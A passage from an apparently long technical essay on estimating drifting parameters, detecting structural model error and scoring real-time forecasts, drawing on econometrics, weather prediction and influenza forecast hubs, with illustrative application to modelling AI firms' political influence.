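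A filter with the correct drift would have a typical error of 0.024 after 12 years, which is only about a tenth better. So over a short record, allowing for drift mainly makes the stated uncertainty more accurate. This may help explain a result in Stock and Watson's *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994). They tested 5,700 forecasting relations between pairs of 76 monthly US series and found widespread instability, but had limited success in using models with drifting coefficients to improve forecasts.

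Experts could supply a prior for q if asked about a period longer than a year. A random drift of 0.01 a year accumulates to about 0.03 over ten years, because the changes partly cancel. Experts can judge whether a coupling of 0.10 could plausibly become 0.07 or 0.13 in a decade more easily than they can judge a yearly variance.

### Why the estimated drift is often zero

Estimating q from the data by maximum likelihood seems more objective, but the estimate is often exactly zero when the true drift is small and nonzero, as Stock and Watson (1998) show in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*. Economists call this the pile-up problem (*An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, 2017).

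The chance of estimating zero drift depends on λ, the number of observations times the ratio of the drift to the reading error. For 20 yearly readings of *b*, λ is 20 × 0.01 / 0.064, or about 3. At that λ, the chance of a zero estimate in Stock and Watson's simulations was 81% or 47%, depending on how the likelihood treats the unknown starting value. They simulated 500 observations, so these figures are only approximate for a series of 20. Yet over 20 years *b* would typically have moved by about 0.045, almost half its initial value of 0.10. With no drift at all, the chances of a zero estimate are 96% and 66%, so a zero estimate is weak evidence that a coupling is constant.

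Their remedy starts from a statistic that measures how unstable the coefficient looks, such as the largest F statistic from testing for a break at each possible date. They simulated the median value of this statistic for each amount of drift. The analyst calculates the statistic from the real data and picks the drift whose median matches it. This estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, so they call it median-unbiased. For example, a statistic of 5.0 corresponds to a λ of 4.2, which for 20 readings of *b* means a drift of 0.013 a year. The remedy reduces the problem, but with a λ of 3 it still returns zero about a third of the time.

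Stock and Watson applied both approaches to quarterly growth in US GDP per person from 1947 to 1995. The drift in the table is the standard deviation of one quarter's change in the trend, in percentage points of annual growth:

| Method | Estimated drift | Trend growth in the 1950s | Trend growth in 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, first version | 0 | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| Maximum likelihood, second version | 0.04 | 1.91% | 1.68% |
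| Largest median-unbiased estimate | 0.13 | 2.25% | 1.36% |

So the same data show either no slowdown or a 0.9-point drop in annual growth, depending on the estimate. The 90% interval around the largest estimate runs from 0 to 0.62, so almost 50 years of quarterly data were not enough to tell which result is right.

### The neutral interest rate

This uncertainty affects policy through the neutral interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Nobody can observe it, so central banks estimate it, often with a model by Kathryn Holston, Thomas Laubach and John Williams. In that model the neutral rate is the sum of the economy's trend growth and a second factor that captures everything else. Both are random walks, and Holston, Laubach and Williams use median-unbiased estimation to set how fast each one drifts.

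Buncic (2021), in *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, found a mistake in how they apply the method to the second factor. Correcting it cut the estimated ratio of drift to noise for the United States from 0.040 to 0.013, which is not statistically different from zero. With data up to 2019, the correction raised the latest estimate of the US neutral rate from 0.48% to about 1.5%, and the euro area's from 0.24% to 1.03%. An inflation-adjusted Federal Reserve rate of 1% would have looked tight by the original estimate but loose by the corrected one.

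In an earlier paper, *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate*, Buncic ran the original procedure on simulated data in which the factor did not drift, and it still found too much drift. The corrected estimates are also open to doubt, because the pile-up problem would tend to produce estimates near zero too. Buncic cites work by Michael Kiley that finds that the data contain little information about how the neutral rate moves. The revisions were largest at the end of the sample, where the estimates are the ones policymakers have to act on. An analyst of AI's political influence would face the same problem with a much shorter record.

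### Did the policy change, or only the shocks?

Economists have a related dispute about why US inflation rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. One explanation is that the Federal Reserve began to respond more strongly to inflation, which would be a change in a coefficient. The other is that the economy suffered larger shocks in the 1970s than afterwards.

Cogley and Sargent's first study, in 2001, found drifting coefficients but assumed that the typical size of shocks was constant. Christopher Sims and James Stock objected that if the size had changed, the estimated coefficients might have drifted to compensate. Cogley and Sargent therefore let both the coefficients and the size of shocks vary in a 2003 paper, which was published in 2005. They used quarterly US data on inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate from 1948 to 2000, and predicted each variable from the values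 of all three in the previous two quarters. Their prior favored very little drift. At its central value, a coefficient would move by about a quarter of its initial standard error over four decades, but they gave this prior little weight so that the data could override it.

Both the shocks and the coefficients turned out to vary, although three combinations of the 21 coefficients accounted for about 95% of the drift. Cogley and Sargent call policy activist if the Federal Reserve eventually raises interest rates by at least one point for each point of expected inflation. The probability that policy was activist rose from 21% in 1975 to 92% in 1985. To find out why earlier tests had found no change in the coefficients, they ran such tests on histories simulated from their own drifting model. All but one of the tests detected the drift less than 30% of the time. The exception detected it 71%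 of the time and also rejected constant coefficients in the real data.

Primiceri (2005), in *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, agreed that policy had become more aggressive, but found that this had a negligible effect on the rest of the economy and that shocks unrelated to policy mattered more. Del Negro and Primiceri (2013), in *Time-Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, a correction published in a journal in 2015, reported that the original algorithm performed its steps in the wrong order. Primiceri had mistakenly assumed that one step could safely ignore the result of another. With the right order, the results were qualitatively similar, but some estimates became smoother and the size of policy shocks varied less, so part of the apparent variation had come from the mistake. Del Negro and Primiceri warned other researchers using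 the same approach to check the order of their steps. They confirmed the error with a test that simulates data from the model itself. Anyone building a filter for AI's effects could run the same test before using real data.

Sims and Zha (2005), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, modelled change in the economy as random jumps between regimes instead of gradual drift. They used six monthly series from 1959 to 2003 and scored each model by the log probability of the data under that model, a measure that penalises unneeded parameters. A difference of 10 between two scores is very strong evidence for the higher-scoring model.

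| Number of regimes | Score if only the size of shocks changes | Score if the policy rule changes too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13,346 | 13,383 |
| 3 | 13,434 | 13,446 |
| 4 | 13,467 | 13,480 |
| 5 | 13,455 | 13,400 |
| 9 | 13,544 | No reliable estimate |

The best model has nine regimes that differ only in the size of the shocks, so Sims and Zha conclude that the policy rule probably did not change. But with two, three or four regimes, the models with a changing policy rule fit better. The conclusion therefore depends on allowing many regimes, some of them very brief, including one that occurred only in September and October 2001.

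AI firms' influence could raise the same question if it starts to differ from its forecasts by more than before. Perhaps *b* has risen from 0.10 to 0.16, or *b* is unchanged and the process noise has doubled. Limits on lobbying might help in the first case but would do much less in the second. A higher *b* pushes influence above its forecast by an average of 0.06 a year, while larger shocks push it both above and below. If *b* has risen, the average surprise takes about five years to reach twice its standard error, given a reading error of 0.064.

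### Breaks, switches and cycles

A random walk suits gradual change, such as companies learning to use AI, but adapts poorly to a sudden break. With an assumed drift of 0.01 a year, the filter absorbs only 14% of a jump in *b* in the first year. If a new law might cause a jump, the analyst can widen the uncertainty about *b* on the date the law takes effect. Adding a standard deviation of 0.03 raises the share absorbed in the first year to 28%. For breaks with unknown dates, *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* describes non-normal errors that allow a drifting coefficient to jump occasionally.

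Regime switching works best when old conditions return, such as when *b* depends on which party controls the government. In the earlier two-value example, the probability that *b* was 0.12 rather than 0.08 rose to 73% after one high observation. If *b* has a 5% chance of switching each year, the probability that it is 0.12 the following year is 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.05, or 71%. The probability of either value can never exceed 95% at the start of a year, but the filter can recover quickly after a switch. In Sims and Zha's data, models in which regimes never returned fit particularly badly. This may not hold for AI, since companies are unlikely to forget how to automate a job.

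The innovations from a filter that assumes a constant coupling give some indication of which model to try:

| Pattern in the innovations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Random signs and a steady size | The coupling is constant |
| Long runs with the same sign, building up slowly | Gradual drift |
| No pattern until a certain date, then a run with one sign that shrinks as the filter adapts | A sudden break |
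| Runs that alternate between two familiar levels | Switching between regimes |
| Random signs but a larger size | Larger shocks, with no change in the coupling |
| Signs that depend on the season or the election calendar | A regular cycle |

A dozen yearly innovations would rarely show any of these clearly, and a missing equation can produce the same long runs as drift.

If a coupling follows a known cycle, building the cycle into the model is better than letting the coupling drift freely. Arnold and Lloyd (2017), in *An approach to periodic, time-varying parameter estimation using nonlinear filtering*, divided each cycle into segments and gave the parameter a constant value in each, with the same values repeating every cycle. They estimated these values with an ensemble Kalman filter. They compared this method with a random walk, using a simulated nerve cell driven by a varying voltage.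 The random walk could follow the voltage if they chose the drift carefully, but it did not guarantee that the estimate would repeat from cycle to cycle. They also used their method to estimate the fraction of measles cases that doctors reported and how transmission varied over the year in England and Wales, New York City and Baltimore before vaccination.

Campaign spending in the US follows a two-year cycle, so *b* could have one value in election years and another in the years between. Twelve years would give six readings for each value. If both values are constant, those readings would reduce the standard deviation of each from 0.030 to 0.020, below the floor of 0.024 for a coupling that drifts by 0.01 a year.

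## Detecting when the model's structure is wrong

All the filters so far revise states and parameters but leave the equations unchanged. If an equation lacks a term, the missing effect still shows up in the data, and the filter often accounts for it by changing a parameter. **Structural model error** is error from missing or wrong equations, which no parameter value can remove. **Parameter compensation** occurs when a parameter moves to a false value because that value hides a structural error.

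### An omitted trend

Suppose that all three couplings in the three-variable model are truly 0.10 (this example is illustrative throughout). The growth factor is then exactly 1. Lobbying also adds 0.02 to influence every year for a reason unrelated to displacement, such as a long dispute over export controls. The true equation for influence is

P′ = 0.9P + 0.10E + 0.02

but the analyst's model has no such constant:

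P′ = 0.9P + bE

While E stays near 1, the two equations agree if *b* is 0.12. The growth factor is then 0.9 + (0.10 × 0.12 × 0.10)^(1/3), or about 1.006, so the filter falsely indicates a self-reinforcing loop.

More data make this worse. In the table, displacement is fixed at 1, the other two couplings are treated as known, and each yearly reading of *b* has the same error as before, 0.064. The table shows the result when the noise averages out. The larger numbers of readings could come from several regions that share the omitted trend.

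| Yearly readings | Estimate of *b* | Calculated standard deviation | Calculated chance that the loop reinforces itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.114 | 0.016 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.118 | 0.009 | 98% |
| 200 | 0.120 | 0.004 | over 99.9% |

The 95% interval still contains the true value with 12 readings, but not with 50. Such estimates converge on the value that brings the wrong model closest to the data, which Wilkinson calls "pseudo-true" in the lecture slides *Uncertainty quantification*.

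The forecasts are still nearly correct. If all three indices start at 1 and there is no noise, the true equations put influence at 1.203 after 20 years, and the version with *b* at 0.12 puts it at 1.208. But if a law halved displacement and held it at 0.5, influence would eventually settle at 0.70, whereas the filter's model would predict 0.60. A model can therefore forecast well for decades and still be wrong about the effects of a policy.

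### The discrepancy term

The standard formal treatment comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In its simplest form, it adds a third term to the usual two:

y = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here f is the model's output for conditions x and parameters θ, and ε is observation error. The new term δ is the **discrepancy**, the difference between reality and the model's output that remains even when the parameters have their true values. Its shape is unknown, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over whole curves.

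For any value of θ, some δ makes the fit perfect. In the lobbying example, with displacement at 1, the data determine only the sum *b* + δ, which is 0.12. A coupling of 0.10 with a discrepancy of 0.02 fits exactly as well as a coupling of 0.05 with a discrepancy of 0.07, so any preference between them must come from the priors.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied this problem in 2014 with a deliberately trivial case, which O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, presents with its results. A machine turns effort x into work. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before friction matters. Its true value is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual output to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). Fitting the straight line without a discrepancy term gave these estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets:

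| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value is 3.0 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and 6.6 with 91. The estimate of 0.656 in the first column was lucky, since unlimited data from the same range would give 0.605.

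Adding the discrepancy term, modelled as a Gaussian process centred on zero, made the posterior for β much wider. The posterior no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. The term improved predictions within the range of the data, and more observations improved them further. But data from efforts up to 4 helped little in predicting the output at 6, because they contain no information about the discrepancy there. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) also describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction.

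Knowledge of the discrepancy itself helped. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required it to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as friction implies. O'Hagan concludes that better prior knowledge of the discrepancy gives a better chance of finding the true parameter, and that extrapolation requires even more of it. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) objects that such conditions on the slope are hard to obtain. It instead fixes the average discrepancy over a range where the model should be nearly right. On the exact curve, setting that average to zero for efforts from 0.2 to 4 gives a β of 0.574, and narrowing the range to 0.2–1 gives 0.628.

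Li and Xiong (2026) extend this approach in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* and report accurate predictions of how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data. The analyst must still fix the average discrepancy over chosen ranges, with zero as the default. In the lobbying example, the default would give *b* = 0.12, and the analyst would have to enter the missing 0.02 by hand to get 0.10.

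An engineer knows that friction wastes effort. The nearest equivalent to that knowledge for *b* would be a record of how AI firms' influence grew before AI displaced anyone, since *b* can't explain that growth. But the firms' lobbying record is short.

### Compensation in weather and climate models

ECMWF's weather model has had a known structural error since the 1990s. On calm, cold nights, the air near the ground mixes very little, but the model mixes it more than observations justify. The model used 150 meters for a length that helps set the strength of the mixing, while one set of measurements suggested 23 meters. Sandu, Beljaars and colleagues (2013), in *Why is it so difficult to represent stably stratified conditions*, tested reducing the mixing. Winds near the ground became more realistic, but the nights became too cold and winter forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere got worse.

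The excess mixing had been offsetting other errors. Sandu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the drag of mountains on the wind, and part to heat exchange between the ground and the air. Doubling one heat-exchange parameter warmed the nights by 0.2 to 2 degrees. ECMWF could not correct the mixing until it had dealt with the other errors, because correcting the mixing alone would have made the forecasts worse. A group that has tuned a model of society for years could likewise find that correcting one error alone makes its forecasts worse.

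People did the tuning in that case, but an ensemble Kalman filter can do it too, as Schirber, Klocke and colleagues (2013) show in *Parameter estimation using data assimilation in an atmospheric general circulation model*. They used 90 ensemble members to estimate four cloud parameters in a climate model. When the artificial data came from the same model, the filter recovered all four values. They then set gravity in the forecasting model to 6.0 m/s² instead of 9.81 and nearly doubled the gas constant. All four estimates still tended to settle, but on the wrong values, because the cloud parameters were compensating for the altered physics.

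When the filter used real observations, about 1.5 million every six hours, it produced new values worth testing for only two parameters. These values improved six-hour wind forecasts but made the model's long-run climate less accurate. Schirber and colleagues list compensation as one of several possible reasons and don't settle on one. One of the two values is suspicious because the parameter is a fraction of rising air, and the filter pushed it past 1.

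### Checks, starting with the simplest

Innovations that keep one sign are the first thing to look for, and checking them takes almost no extra computation. In the lobbying example, if the analyst holds *b* at 0.10, the innovations average 0.02, but each has a standard deviation of 0.064. About 62% would be positive, compared with half if the model were correct, and the average would take about 41 years to reach twice its standard error. A filter that updates *b* also hides the evidence, because changes in *b* compensate for the structural error. After 12 years it has absorbed most of the trend, leaving an average innovation of only about 0.006. A second filter with the couplings fixed at their prior means avoids this compensation, so its innovations are worth checking too.

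Persistent innovations don't show which equation is wrong, or even that any equation is wrong, because a biased indicator can also produce them.

The next sign is a parameter or correction that changes with the calendar or an outside event. *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors* (Bonavita, 2021) found a clear daily cycle, strongest near the ground, in the corrections that ECMWF's system made to its forecasts in August 2019. Over most of Africa, the average correction to surface pressure changed sign between midnight and noon. Random errors would not follow a daily cycle, so Bonavita attributes the pattern to a daily error in the model.

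Suppose the omitted lobbying came only in election years, at 0.04 every second year. If the filter allowed *b* to drift by 0.01 a year, its estimate of *b* would swing by just 0.0015 on either side of 0.12, which nobody would notice. Averaging the innovations separately for election years and other years would show the difference more directly, though it would again take about 40 years to become clear in a single national series.

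Comparing estimates from different regions or indicators can reveal the problem sooner. With the omitted trend, the apparent coupling is 0.10 + 0.02/E, where E is displacement, so a region with displacement of 0.5 would give 0.14 and a region with displacement of 2 would give 0.11. If the analyst has reason to think the true coupling is the same everywhere, this difference points to a missing term. The difference would reach twice its standard error after about 78 yearly readings from each kind of region. Seven regions of each kind could supply these in 12 years if their disturbances are independent.

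A national average can conceal such conflicts. Bonavita found that positive and negative correlations in different parts of the world nearly cancelled out in the global figure. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, therefore compare a climate model with observations by latitude band. They treat a variable as structurally wrong if no parameter values can match it, allowing for known uncertainties. They also warn that a variable can be wrongly flagged because the search tried too few parameter combinations. If the data restrict each of five parameters to 5% of its range, a million random trials would find on average only 0.3 acceptable combinations.

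Forecasting withheld data is the most demanding check, provided the analyst chooses the data well. In the lobbying example, a random sample of years with displacement near 1 would not reveal the error, because the wrong model forecasts those years correctly. Data from outside the fitted range can expose it. In the machine example, the line fitted to unlimited data from efforts between 0.1 and 4 predicts an output of 3.39 at an effort of 6, where the actual output is 3.00. For AI's effects, the analyst could withhold the regions with the most displacement, or an indicator that the filter never used. The test should also cover long horizons, since Schirber and colleagues' parameters passed at six hours but failed on the climate.

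### What the remedies cost

The table applies several remedies to the lobbying example. Each row starts from the same prior for *b*, 0.10 ± 0.03, and the true value is 0.10.

| Approach | Estimate of *b* after 12 years | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.114 ± 0.016 | Converges on 0.12 |
| Raise the process noise from 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.113 ± 0.018 | Converges on 0.12, more slowly |
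| Add a bias state | 0.108 ± 0.023 | 0.110 ± 0.021 |
| Weight models with and without the bias state | 0.112 ± 0.019 | 0.116 ± 0.015 |
| Compare regions in an experiment | 0.100 ± 0.026 | Converges on 0.10 |

Raising the process noise is the easiest response but the least useful, because the noise averages zero while the missing effect always acts in the same direction. Yang and colleagues found something similar in controlled experiments, where allowing for structural error still biased the parameters towards values that compensated for it. They drop the inconsistent variables instead. This loses whatever information those variables could have contributed, although neighbouring latitude bands may supply some of it.

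History matching, another cautious option, keeps every parameter value whose prediction is within three standard deviations of the observation, and doesn't rank the values it keeps. Wilkinson suggests it works better than ordinary estimation when the model is wrong, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. Applied to the average of 12 readings, it would keep every *b* from 0.065 to 0.175, a range too wide to show whether the loop grows. After 200 readings, the range would be 0.106 to 0.134, which excludes the true value.

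**Weak-constraint assimilation** treats the model's error as an unknown and estimates it. ECMWF's main method, 4D-Var, fits a run of the model to all the observations in a 12-hour window. The usual version assumes that the model is perfect within the window, while the weak-constraint version adds a forcing term to the equations to represent the error, and estimates that term too. ECMWF ran an early version for some years without significant benefit, but a revised one reduced temperature biases in the stratosphere by up to 50%.

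At the time of Bonavita's study, ECMWF used the correction only in the stratosphere, where errors are broad and change slowly. Lower in the atmosphere, errors are smaller in scale and intermittent, and observations are less evenly spread. *Towards an unbiased stratospheric analysis* emphasises that the method also needs some data that require no bias correction. ECMWF has satellite measurements of that quality, but there is no comparable indicator for AI firms' influence.

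In a filter, the simplest version is a bias state. The analyst adds the unknown constant *m* from the earlier likelihood profile to the equation for influence, and the filter estimates it. *m* changes influence itself, so its effect carries over into later years, unlike that of a bias in an indicator. In the table, *m* has a prior of 0 ± 0.03, which is as wide as the prior for *b*, so the filter divides the surplus of 0.02 equally between them. As with an uncertain fading rate, more years of data at the same displacement can't separate *b* from *m*. A narrower prior for *m* would make the estimate of *b* more precise but more biased.

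Running several rival models shows the structural uncertainty, and epidemic forecasters often combine models for similar reasons. The analyst can weight the models in the same way as rival values of *b*, by how probable each one made the new observations. But in the example, the wrong model, which omits *m*, starts with half the weight and ends with 56%, no matter how much data the analyst collects. Both models fit equally well, and the wrong one gains slightly because its early forecasts cover a narrower range.

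The weights can move further only if displacement changes. For example, one fully specified version could have *b* at 0.12 and no trend, and another could have *b* at 0.10 and the trend of 0.02. At a displacement of 2, their forecasts would differ by 0.02, and the odds would take about 47 readings on average to reach 10 to 1 in favor of the second. If every model in the set is wrong, the weights may still converge on one of them, so a weight near 100% does not prove that a model is right.

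Randomized experiments can remove the confounding. A government could, for instance, assign retraining grants to districts by lottery. If the grants reduced displacement from 1.0 to 0.5 in the districts that received them, the two groups' influence the next year would differ by 0.5*b*, after subtracting what remained from the year before. The omitted 0.02 affects both groups, so it cancels. But each comparison has an error of 0.18 instead of 0.064, so matching the precision of one ordinary reading takes eight comparisons, or 16 district-years of data.

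Policy changes can serve the same purpose without a lottery, but states rarely adopt them at random. If states pass laws against displacement because AI firms are already gaining influence there, comparing them with states that have no such laws brings back the confounding that the comparison was meant to remove. A lottery or a staggered start date set in advance avoids this problem. Any comparison between places, however, would miss the effect of lobbying Congress.

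## Testing forecasts in real time: influenza

A model can look accurate on past data because its builders chose the equations and settings after seeing what happened. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. Influenza forecasting is probably the best-documented case of real-time data assimilation for a system that human behavior affects. People decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or look up their symptoms, and news coverage can influence all three decisions.

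### A filter for flu seasons

In 2012, Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck applied an ensemble filter to past flu seasons in New York City and found that it could predict the timing of the peak more than seven weeks ahead. Shaman, Karspeck and colleagues (2013), in *Real-Time Influenza Forecasts during the 2012–2013 Season*, then ran a similar system every week for 108 US cities. Their model divides N people into those who are susceptible (S), those who are infectious (I) and the rest, who are immune:

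dS/dt = (N − S − I)/L − βSI/N − α

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D + α

Immunity lasts for an average time L, after which people become susceptible again. An infection lasts for an average time D, and travelers bring in α new infections a day. The contact rate β equals R₀/D, where R₀ is the number of people that one infectious person would infect if everybody were susceptible. The virus spreads more easily in dry air, so R₀ depends on the humidity q:

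R₀ = R₀min + (R₀max − R₀min) × e^(−180q)

For each city, 200 ensemble members started with different states and parameters. Every week, an ensemble adjustment Kalman filter updated S, I and the parameters L, D, R₀max and R₀min. The travel term stayed fixed at one infection every ten days. The only observation was an estimate of new infections, so the filter adjusted the other variables and the parameters through their covariances with new infections.

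That estimate combined two sources. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how many patients in each city had flu-like symptoms. Shaman and colleagues multiplied this by the share of such patients in the region who tested positive for influenza, which removed most of the signal from colds. The result was available six days after the end of each week.

A forecast counted as accurate if the ensemble's most common peak week was within one week of the observed peak. Accuracy rose from 19% to 74% over the season. At the end of December, when most cities were still two to four weeks from their peak, it was 63%, nearly twice that of the best forecast based on past seasons. Accuracy varied widely between cities. Forecasts for Buffalo and Kansas City were accurate throughout the season, while those for Chicago and Phoenix never were.

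### Why forecasts sharpen near the peak

Early data can be used to estimate how fast infections are growing, but a small error in the growth rate shifts the predicted peak more when the peak is far away. Suppose that infections grow at a rate of either 0.5 or 0.6 a week, and ignore the slowdown before the peak. If infections still have to rise 100-fold, the peak is ln(100)/0.5 = 9.2 weeks away at the lower rate and 7.7 weeks away at the higher one. If they have to rise only fivefold, the peak is 3.2 weeks away at the lower rate and 2.7 at the higher one.

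The size of the peak is harder to predict because early growth depends on R₀ multiplied by the susceptible share of the population. An R₀ of 2.8 with 50% susceptible gives the same product, 1.4, as an R₀ of 1.75 with 80% susceptible. Growth stops when the product falls to 1, which happens after about 14% of the population has been infected in the first case and 23% in the second. The filter can distinguish these cases only once growth starts to slow, and only if the fraction of infections that the indicator captures is known. A model of AI's effects would have the same difficulty predicting where a rise will level off before it starts to slow.

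### When the meaning of a search changed

In early 2013, Google Flu Trends reported more than double the level of flu-like illness measured by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose figures it was designed to predict. In 17 of the 108 cities, the season's estimated infections exceeded the model's entire population. The total never passed 70% of the population in the seven past seasons that Shaman and colleagues had used for calibration, but it did in 60 cities in 2012–13. They suspected that the filter was also distorting the parameters to compensate for the model's simplifications.

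The bias also moved the peak being forecast. In nine of ten regions, an indicator based on CDC data peaked in the last week of December, while the one based on Google's data peaked one to four weeks later. Many forecasts that a city's peak had passed counted as wrong because the Google-based indicator kept rising, although the real outbreak had probably peaked already. The 63% accuracy therefore measures how well the system predicted the Google-based indicator, which tracked influenza imperfectly.

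Shaman and colleagues blamed intense media coverage and unusually severe strains, which may have sent more people to the doctor. But coverage of one bad winter can't explain the whole error, because Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Google's search engine had also begun suggesting related searches in 2011 and, in 2012, showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Either change could have increased the number of flu searches per sick person. Google's formula stayed the same even though the right observation operator had changed.

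Correcting Google's fast flu estimates with slower, more reliable CDC data would have made them more accurate. Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a projection from older CDC figures. A model that combined the two and adjusted for Google's recent errors had an average error of 0.23.

AI companies' usage data carry the same risk. If a chatbot started adding news headlines to its answers, the number of conversations about news could jump without anyone relying on the chatbot more. A yearly survey with unchanged wording could help a filter detect this, but the correction would come late.

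### How forecast hubs work

Before CDC organized its first flu forecasting challenge in 2013–14, many groups published their forecasts months or years after the season, with different targets and measures of accuracy, according to CDC's Rebecca Borchering in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. The early forecasts were poor. *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention’s predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* reports that only one of the 13 forecasts submitted at the start of December predicted the national peak to within a week.

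CDC's challenge, now called FluSight, became a forecast hub, where many teams forecast the same numbers under the same rules. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes those rules. Each week, teams forecast hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead for the country, every state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. To be included in the combined forecast, they had to submit 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, by the end of the due date.

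The hub also publishes a no-change forecast as a baseline, with the last reported value as its median and a spread based on past weekly changes. The combined forecast, called an ensemble, is the median of the teams' values at each quantile. Public archives let anyone check what a team predicted and when. The largest archive may be the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which held over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

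### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast should be close to the outcome and represent its uncertainty accurately. The simplest check is **coverage**, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. 95% intervals should contain 95% of outcomes, but a forecaster could achieve this with intervals that are usually too wide to be useful and occasionally far too narrow.

Hubs therefore also use the **weighted interval score**, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend for forecasts that consist of intervals instead of a full distribution. For one interval from l to u, which should miss a fraction α of outcomes, the score is

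IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome y falls outside the interval)

With K intervals and a median m, the weighted score is

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ(αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. As *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* explains, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

Take two invented forecasts of the labor share, both with a median of 53.0%. One has a 50% interval from 52.8 to 53.2 and a 95% interval from 52.4 to 53.6. If the outcome is 52.3, the median contributes ½ × 0.7 = 0.35. The 50% interval is 0.4 wide and misses by 0.5, so it contributes 0.25 × (0.4 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.60. The 95% interval is 1.2 wide and misses by 0.1, so it contributes 0.025 × (1.2 + 40 × 0.1) = 0.13. The total of 1.08 divided by 2.5 gives 0.43. The other forecast has intervals twice as wide:

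| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | Score if the outcome is 53.0 | Score if the outcome is 52.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 52.8–53.2 | 52.4–53.6 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Wide | 52.6–53.4 | 51.8–54.2 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The narrow forecast wins when nothing changes, and the wide one wins when the labor share falls sharply.

### How the hubs performed

Combining models usually works well. In the 2017–18 flu season, a combination of 21 models was more accurate than any of its components and came second in the CDC's challenge (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019, *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*). *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks of the pandemic. The combined forecast had 39% less error than the no-change forecast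 (a relative score of 0.61), and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. The combined forecast was the best one less often than any other model, but it was rarely among the worst.

FluSight's combined forecast has also beaten the no-change forecast every season since 2021–22, though many individual models have done even better. The table's figures for the first two seasons come from Mathis and colleagues. For later seasons, the scores and coverage come from Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, and the ranks come from *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). The samples differ, so small differences between seasons mean little.

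| Season | Combined forecast's error relative to no change | Rank | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.82 | 2nd of 23 | 86% |
| 2022–23 | 0.77 | 5th of 18 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 8th of 32 | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 0.60 | 20th of 42 | 91% |

FluSight continued in 2025–26, and a national chart from CDC (2026) in February shows forecasts from 33 models.

Average coverage hides poor performance in the weeks when a warning would have been most useful. Flu admissions rose unusually early and fast in the autumn of 2022. Weekly coverage of the combined forecast's 95% intervals fell as low as 29% one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. Only one model, which was based on human judgment, kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. The COVID-19 models likewise tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Coverage in 2024–25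 may also have been worse than the table shows, because Frutos and colleagues left out roughly the first six weeks of forecasts. *Generative diffusion models* reports that the combined forecast's 90% intervals contained only 76% of outcomes that season.

The way a hub combines forecasts affects the coverage of its prediction intervals. Taking the median at each quantile discards much of the disagreement between models. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compared this method with averaging the models' whole probability distributions. Over two flu seasons, averaging the distributions raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from 81% to 96% and reduced the error relative to a forecast of no change from 0.80 to 0.73.

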